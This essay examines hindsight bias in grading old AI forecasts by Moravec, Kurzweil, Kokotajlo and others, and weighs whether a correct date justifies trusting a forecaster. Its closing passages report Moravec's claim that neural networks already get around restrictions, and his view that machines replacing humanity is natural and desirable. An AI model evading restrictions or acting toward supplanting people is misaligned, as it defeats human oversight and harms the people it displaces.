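Critics who now say that anybody could have extended a line on a graph to the 2020s may be showing hindsight bias too, because few informed people expected such capable machines so soon. Roese and Vohs report that the bias grows when people can tell a good story about what happened. Here the story is easy to tell: computers got cheaper, networks got bigger and machines began to talk. It leaves out the decades when most researchers, including Moravec, thought neural networks were a dead end.

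One way to detect bias on either side is to check whether graders give hits and misses the same leeway. A grader who accepts that the robot forecast was "almost right" should also consider whether the chatbot forecast was "almost wrong". Tetlock found that experts who explained the world through one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, were especially reluctant to change their minds. *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of his book, reports that after a surprise, hedgehogs moved only 19% as far as their own earlier probabilities required, compared with 59% for "foxes", who drew on many ideas. Hardware parity and the view that computing power hardly matters are both big ideas of this kind.

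### How the bias gets into a grade

Hindsight bias most easily affects the grading of vague sentences. Moravec predicted that his factory computers would produce "efficient programs and arrays of settings". A reader who knows about neural networks notices the word "settings". If programs written by hand had produced the chatbots, the same reader would probably have noticed "efficient programs" instead. Fischhoff's students did something similar when they judged how much the officers' caution had mattered. A prediction deserves little credit if it would have been counted as correct in either case.

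Graders can also misjudge which forecasts were bold. Students who did not know how one of Fischhoff's stories ended guessed that other students would give its unlikely ending a probability of 8%, while those who believed this ending had happened guessed 18%. Suppose a forecaster gave 60% to an event that informed people at the time gave 8%. When it happens, the forecaster earns credit for having given it 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 times the probability they did. If a grader later assumes that informed people gave it 18%, the ratio drops to 3.3, and the forecaster loses more than half the credit.

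A list of claims drawn up in 2026 will also tend to favour those about language over those about robots. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may not notice reports that something has failed to happen. For example, nobody announced at the end of 2010 that there was still no robot to clean the bathroom. A grader can reduce this bias by copying out every dated claim in a chapter before marking any of them.

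### Remedies

Warning graders about hindsight bias is unlikely to help. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports no discernible effect from warnings. General training in judging one's own thinking also made no significant difference in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. After a task, the study's 399 participants misremembered how confident they had been beforehand, with their memories shifted 0.36 standard deviations toward how well they had done. Expertise may not protect graders either. The 1991 review found less bias among people familiar with a task, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no link between expertise and bias.

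The best-supported remedy is to consider the opposite, which means explaining how things could have turned out differently. In one experiment that Roese and Vohs cite, doctors learned the correct diagnosis of a case and then estimated how likely it had seemed beforehand. Giving a reason for each of the other possible diagnoses reduced their hindsight bias but did not remove it. Someone grading Moravec could explain how household robots might have arrived before fluent chatbots, perhaps because a company found a cheap way to record millions of hours of people doing chores.

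Roese and Vohs call thinking of alternative outcomes a consistently effective way to reduce hindsight bias, while Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller hindsight effects. Both can be right, because Guilbault and colleagues pooled all kinds of attempts, and ineffective methods could have masked an effective one. The method can also backfire, because people who struggle to think of ten alternatives tend to conclude that the real outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend no more than two or three.

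It is also unclear why considering the opposite works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people may settle on a midpoint between two possibilities, or feel less certain and choose a middling answer. That would correct an estimate that was too high, but it would not recover what people thought in 1999. It could even make a grade less accurate if the event really had been easy to foresee. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* also found little evidence that the method improves doctors' reasoning in practice.

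It may be simpler to ask graders for two answers, one with hindsight and one without. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome first judged its probability with hindsight, giving 59% on average. When then asked to judge it as if they did not know the outcome, they gave 49%, about the same as people who made the judgement without hindsight first. Fischhoff's students, who barely adjusted, had answered only the second question. Answering both may have made the difference between the questions clear. Asking graders of old forecasts to do the same would take little extra work, though one experiment is limited evidence.

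None of these experiments tested removing the author's name and the dates from a text. Doing so should reduce bias in graders who admire or dislike Kurzweil, but they would still know about ChatGPT. Graders also need to know when a forecast was due, so an editor would have to replace "by 2010" with a phrase like "within twelve years" and give graders the starting date only when they check the result.

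Setting specific criteria in advance ought to help with vague sentences. In Aiyer and colleagues' study, participants who believed that results should not count were still swayed by them, so a general promise to be fair is not enough. A useful rule would specify which machine must do what, and where, for a forecast to count as a hit.

Using several graders reduces random disagreement, such as the wide spread among the volunteers who marked Kurzweil's forecasts, but it does not remove a shared bias. Fischhoff's figures were averages over groups of about twenty people, and the bias was still clear. If each grader overestimates how expected an event was by about ten points, the average of a hundred graders will also be about ten points too high.

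Old documents are probably the best source for what people expected. Robin Hanson's 1998 review and Hal Finney's 1999 message give opinions of Moravec's work from people who could not have known about chatbots. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* also offers some hope that people can be helped to reconstruct past perspectives. But Hanson and Finney are only two readers, and they chose to write about Moravec, so their views may not represent informed opinion at the time.

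### Language models as graders

Language models already help grade forecasts, and they drafted much of *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, which grades Moravec's forecast of computer prices. A model can apply one written rule to thousands of claims. It can also grade each passage with no memory of its earlier grading, so a researcher can have it grade the same text several times under different instructions. Many of Baron and Hershey's students, by contrast, said they remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them.

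A model trained on text up to 2026 has been exposed to the outcomes, and probably to discussions of Moravec. Removing his name from a passage will not help if the model can identify the passage from his metaphor of a flooded landscape. Telling the model to judge as if it were 1998 would not remove the later information. Fischhoff's students received a similar instruction and mostly failed to follow it. All the hindsight experiments described here tested people, so they cannot show whether a model would do better.

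Questions can also give away their answers, as Paleka and colleagues found with AI forecasting systems. A list of old forecasts compiled in 2026 has the same weakness. A model asked to estimate how likely machines fluent in language seemed in 1999 can infer from the question that such machines probably exist now.

A model trained only on text from before 2000 could be much better at judging which forecasts were bold. Its makers would have to exclude later editions and misdated web pages, since even one modern preface to *Mind Children* could reveal a good deal about later events. The model would also reflect what people published, which may differ from what most experts believed. It could not be used to check which forecasts came true, so a person or a current model would have to do that.

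### Testing graders of old AI forecasts

None of the experiments described here asked people to grade decades-old AI forecasts. The closest real task may be reviewing old medical notes. Edward Banham-Hall and Sian Stevens concluded in 2019 that hindsight bias has a critical effect on how clinicians judge the quality of past care, according to *Hindsight Bias*, an essay on science and the law. But clinicians usually have a detailed record of what the doctor knew, which graders of AI forecasts seldom have.

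An experiment on AI forecasts would need graders who do not know the outcome, but most adults have heard of chatbots. Researchers could instead use obscure claims, such as Moravec's forecast that factory vehicles would find their own way by about 2000. Some graders would learn what happened, some would read a false outcome, and the rest would read only the forecast. All would then rate how clearly the passage predicted each possible outcome, how surprising it would have seemed to informed readers at the time, and how good its reasoning was. Differences between the groups would show how much the outcome affected each rating.

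Studying hindsight bias about famous outcomes takes a slower method, like the one Fischhoff and Beyth used for Nixon's trips. Researchers could collect judgements now on forecasts for the 2030s, including how bold each one seems and what would count as success. In 2040, they could ask new graders to reconstruct those judgements and compare the two sets.

If hindsight shifts grades by 0.39 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 100 graders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a remedy that halves the bias would take about 825 graders in each of four groups (told the outcome or not, given the remedy or not), or 3,300 in all. That may be one reason the evidence on remedies is unclear. Having each person grade many passages would reduce the number of graders needed, but a grader who has seen several outcomes may start to guess what the experiment is about.

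## Whether a good past date is a reason to trust the forecaster now

A grader who allows for hindsight may still conclude that Moravec made a good prediction of when cheap computers would match the brain's processing power. People who read about him in 2026 usually also want to know whether to believe what he predicts now. How much they should defer to him, that is, move their own opinion towards his because he holds it, depends partly on how they came to hear of him.

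### One event and many dates

Researchers at the Singularity Institute collected 257 predictions about AI published since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Experts made 62 of these, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the rest. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts' dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert dates. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI showed much the same pattern.

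So many dates have been published that some are bound to be close by chance. Suppose a hundred people each pick a year at random from the same century. On average, about ten of them will be within five years of the AI's actual arrival, and the chance that none will be is about one in 38,000. So the fact that someone got the date right is almost no evidence that anybody can forecast AI.

A correct date is still some evidence that the forecaster's method was sound. Suppose five of the hundred forecasters had a sound method, which gave them a 30% chance of coming within five years of the event, while the other 95 were guessing and had a 10% chance. On average, 1.5 sound forecasters and 9.5 guessers will succeed. A successful forecaster therefore has about a one-in-seven chance of being sound, up from one in twenty before the event. Someone who first heard of Moravec in a 2026 article about his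 success has to start from one in twenty, because the article would have been about somebody else if another date had come true. They can start higher only if something besides the date, such as the quality of his argument, distinguishes him from the other forecasters.

A correct date is weaker evidence if the forecaster gave several and admirers quote the best one. With five independent dates, a guesser has a 41% chance that at least one falls within five years of the event, and a sound forecaster has an 83% chance. A hit is then about twice as likely from the sound forecaster, compared with three times as likely when each gives one date. Moravec gave at least four dates between 1978 and 1999, though he attached conditions to some of them.

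The mathematician I. J. Good also kept changing his date, but was less lucky. In 1962, according to Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building one with a baby's intelligence would then mostly require spending many times as much. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, and the date at 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Moravec, who also expected robots to start at the level of a lizard, had a long record of computer prices to work from, which is a reason to think better of his date. But if such a machine had appeared in 1980, journalists might now credit Good with foresight.

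Real forecasters are not independent of one another like the hundred in the example. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. If a hundred dates amount to twenty independent guesses, the chance that at least one lands within five years drops to 88%, which makes a success slightly more impressive. But other futurists' agreement with Moravec is weak support for him, since many of them had read his work. Huxiu lists Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky among the people on early mailing lists who discussed the questions he raised.

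It is also doubtful whether some famous failed forecasts were ever made. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser had other reasons to distrust the article, such as its giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

### When a bold success is a bad sign

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) against giving forecasters extra credit for correct predictions that hardly anybody else made. They used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from the Wall Street Journal to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor judgement.

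The newspaper data covered three years of quarterly forecasts for interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The analyst with the worst overall record had correctly called six unusual events, the most of any analyst. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for everyone else's, Denrell told Harvard Business Review in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013).

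Denrell's example of a lucky hit was Sung Won Sohn, who made the closest forecast in the last period of the data. Sohn expected high inflation when most others expected low inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods he ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang explains that people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions. Suppose, as an invented example, that inflation typically differs from its usual level by one percentage point, and forecasters hear a rumour that is typically wrong by the same amount. The best forecast is then halfway between the usual level and the rumoured one. A careful forecaster predicts that halfway point, while a rash one predicts the rumoured level. When inflation comes in more than two points above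 its usual level, the rash forecaster will have predicted this 64% of the time and the careful one only 6%. Across all years, though, the rash forecaster's typical error is 1 point and the careful one's is 0.7.

Denrell went further in the interview, but his claim that successful bold predictions do not signal competence at all is too strong as a general rule. In the invented case, bold successes are a bad sign because some forecasters are rash and everyone hears the same rumour. A forecaster with better information than the others would also correctly predict more extreme events, and would deserve the credit.

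Unlike Sohn, Moravec reached his figure for computer prices by extending a trend through decades of data, and anybody could check it. His forecast that universal robots would be cooking and cleaning by 2010 is closer to the behaviour Fang describes, because he had seen robot vision improve in the laboratory and expected new industries to follow within about ten years.

### How long accuracy lasts

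The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world politics and economics. The organisers called the top 2% in each year superforecasters, and by Tetlock's account about 70% of them kept that rank the following year. But most of the questions resolved within a year or so and each person answered many of them, whereas Moravec forecast decades ahead and only a handful of his claims have resolved.

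In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity, which tested whether accuracy over a few years goes with particular views about the distant future. Its follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated AI.

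| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

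The specialists gave these outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Someone who had deferred on AI to the people with the best general record would have chosen the wrong group.

The AI specialists' advantage may not have come from better knowledge. Specialists in climate technology were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, perhaps because people who work on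 a technology expect more of it. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. This is encouraging for Moravec's way of forecasting computer prices, but it is less of a reason to defer to Moravec himself, since anyone with the data can extend a trend line.

The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy so far and their beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100. Accurate forecasters disagreed with one another about as much as inaccurate ones did, so a reader who wanted to defer to the most accurate people would have found no shared opinion to adopt. The result does not mean that accurate forecasters judge distant risks badly, because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

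Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The two groups had four months of discussion and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

### Forecasters with more than one dated claim

At the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest began asking its readers to forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They did well at forecasting scores on tests related to AI research. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They did worse on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI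 to reach a combined annualized $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% confidence intervals for revenue contained the actual figure.

Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The later group's forecasts of the research tests scored 0.07 points better, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason the groups scored so similarly is that people can agree about test scores and disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away, thinks such tests are a poorer guide to it than Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, does. A year of accurate forecasts about test scores cannot settle that disagreement.

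Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report described the mechanism of AI progress better than Moravec had, came third of the 421. Her result is some evidence that people who describe the mechanism well also forecast well a year ahead, but it is only one person's result in one year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project and lead author of *AI 2027*, has a longer record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the story with him. He predicted that AI revenue in 2023 would cover training costs of over $100 million, and it did. He also predicted a fight between America and China over chips, but he expected it in 2024 and it happened in 2022.

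Most of Kokotajlo's credit is for predicting the order of developments. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots. The chatbots would then write notes to themselves before answering, and finally work in groups, calling on one another and checking the results. AI companies developed their systems in roughly that order. He said he had simply asked at each stage what the obvious next step would be, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

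He also made mistakes about how events would unfold. He expected companies to produce capable agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances. Companies instead trained them on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He wrongly expected AI propaganda to split liberals and conservatives onto separate internets by 2026, and he overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026 when there are already billions.

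Kokotajlo's essay is harder to attribute to luck than a single correct date, because it contains many claims and puts the main steps in the right order. But Collier reviewed it after *AI 2027* had made Kokotajlo well known, and she did not compare it with other essays from 2021. She and Kokotajlo also chose what to discuss after they knew the outcome.

Collier asked how much this record should raise her trust in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that the newer scenario covers less time but more technological change, including an intelligence explosion. His successes came from working out what people could do next with language models. Nobody can yet check how well he forecasts a world in which AI does the research.

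He named Shane Legg as someone who had been right early. Legg was predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the late 2020s before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average of his expectations. The forecast is still unresolved, but these figures describe a spread of dates, so graders can score it without inventing a spread themselves, which they have to do for Moravec.

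Legg also helped to build what he had predicted. DeepMind became a leading AI laboratory, and AI might have progressed more slowly without it. If AGI arrives in 2028, it will be partly because people like Legg believed the date and worked towards it. The correct date would then be a reason to trust his judgement about which research was worth doing, but weaker evidence that he can predict when events outside his control will happen. Belief and effort do not guarantee the date, since Kokotajlo also mentioned Dario Amodei, who had expected AGI by now.

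Kurzweil has two dates outstanding. He predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and called this prediction "key (and consistent)". Armstrong and Sotala use it as an example of a forecast that needs no interpretation. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he set 2045 as the date of the singularity, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Keeping the same date for decades makes a forecast easy to grade. It could also mean that Kurzweil gave too little weight to what he learned later, such as how slowly robots were improving.

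If the 2029 forecast came true, it would be weak support for the 2045 forecast. The 2029 forecast requires a machine that converses well for two hours, while the 2045 forecast requires computing power to keep growing very fast for another sixteen years. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every year, it would grow about 65,000-fold between those dates. If it keeps doubling every three and a half years, as it has on graphics cards since 2010, it will grow only about 24-fold.

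### Reasons to defer to Moravec, and reasons not to

A date in the 2020s was well within the range of opinion among Moravec's colleagues. In 1972, researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022.

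Moravec's reason for the date was much more unusual. John McCarthy, who supervised his doctorate and had coined the term "artificial intelligence", maintained that a 1960s mainframe doing a million instructions a second would be enough for human-level AI once McCarthy's research programme was complete. Moravec thought it would take ten million times as much computing power, as Huxiu recounts. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Moravec disagreed with one of the most eminent people in his field on a clear question and turned out to be far closer to the truth.

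That is the strongest argument for listening to him, though it is a better reason to trust his judgement about what drives AI progress than his ability to pick a year. He also published his arithmetic, so critics could find its weak points, as Hanson did in 1998. In a way, this means readers have less need to defer to him, because they can weigh the argument themselves.

Moravec's dates do not look like wishful thinking either. According to one theory, people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life. Moravec wrote a lot about uploading minds into computers, but he said in his 2026 interview that even in the 1990s he had not expected to live long enough to do it.

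Moravec's reputation depends largely on one development, the rise of language models, and he was wrong about how it would happen. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", which takes only money and hard work, from progress that needs new insights, which is much harder to date. A forecaster who predicts that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's computing power assumes that only grind remains. That argument works only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is needed. Moravec could not show this, and he dismissed neural networks, the insight that made the computing power useful.

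He reasoned in the same way about fusion power. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (November 1998), the interviewer pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and still were, and asked if they would turn out like fusion. Moravec replied that fusion "now seems only 10 years away". One type of experimental machine had gone from 1% to over 30% of the conditions for net power since 1995. Ten years later, no fusion experiment had produced more energy than it used. He may have been half joking, but his forecast illustrates how rapid progress towards a threshold can slow down before reaching it.

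### Four subjects, four answers

Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on when experts are reliable and found that quick feedback on their guesses was one of the most important conditions. Moravec got much more feedback on some of the subjects he wrote about than on others. Brooks (2026) similarly complains that people jump between areas that move at very different speeds and assume they all move at the same speed. Both points are reasons to decide separately for each subject how far to trust Moravec.

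Moravec got his best feedback on the price of computing, because new machines went on sale every year and he could add them to his chart. His record there is good. But someone who wants to know what computers will cost in 2035 has little reason to ask him, because his method depends far more on up-to-date prices than on who applies it. He stopped publishing a few years after *Robot* came out, and the slower progress of graphics cards since 2010 is public information.

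Moravec's general view that more computing power leads to more capable machines deserved more weight in 1998 than it got, but experiments with language models are now much better evidence for it than his opinion. He described himself to his interviewer as a spectator, so he is probably relying on the same public evidence as everyone else when he says that human-level AI will not take long. In the 2022 tournament, the median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. A date that combines many forecasters' views is therefore a better starting point than one from Moravec, Kurzweil or Kokotajlo alone.

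Moravec was a roboticist, but his worst forecasts were about the kind of machines he built himself, so his expertise did not prevent these errors. Brooks, another roboticist, had worked in AI and robotics for 42 years when he published his list of forecasts in 2018, and his cautious forecasts about household robots have been much more accurate. That is a reason to trust Brooks more than Moravec on robotics. But his record could also be a poor guide if robots began to improve as quickly as language models did, just as the superforecasters' record was a poor guide to AI in 2022.

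The press now quotes Moravec most dramatically on the fate of humanity. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) opens with his words from 1987, "This is the end". In its headline, Huxiu announces that his AI prophecy has come true and then warns that people may be unable to control neural networks. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* refers to his "vindication" and then asks about machines succeeding humanity. A reader could easily extend the credit for his hardware forecast to his views on human extinction.

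His earlier account of that future depended on the part of the mechanism he got wrong. In *Mind Children* he imagined machines as humanity's children, who would support their ageing parents for a while before going their own way. He assumed then that people would decide every detail of the machines' motives and code them in, as Huxiu explains. The peaceful handover is much less secure if programmers can't write those motives.

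Moravec now doubts that people can control neural networks, and points to ways the networks already get around restrictions. That evidence is relevant, but he has no special standing to interpret it because he ignored neural networks for most of his career. Researchers who test these systems get far more feedback on the question than he does.

Moravec also holds that the replacement of humanity would be natural, and according to a summary of Platt's 1995 interview, he called it desirable as well as inevitable. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, once debated him in Germany and argued that he was in effect talking about the genocide of biological humans. Moravec recalled thinking that no species lasts forever. They disagreed about what would be good, and Moravec's success in forecasting the price of computers doesn't help decide which of them was right.
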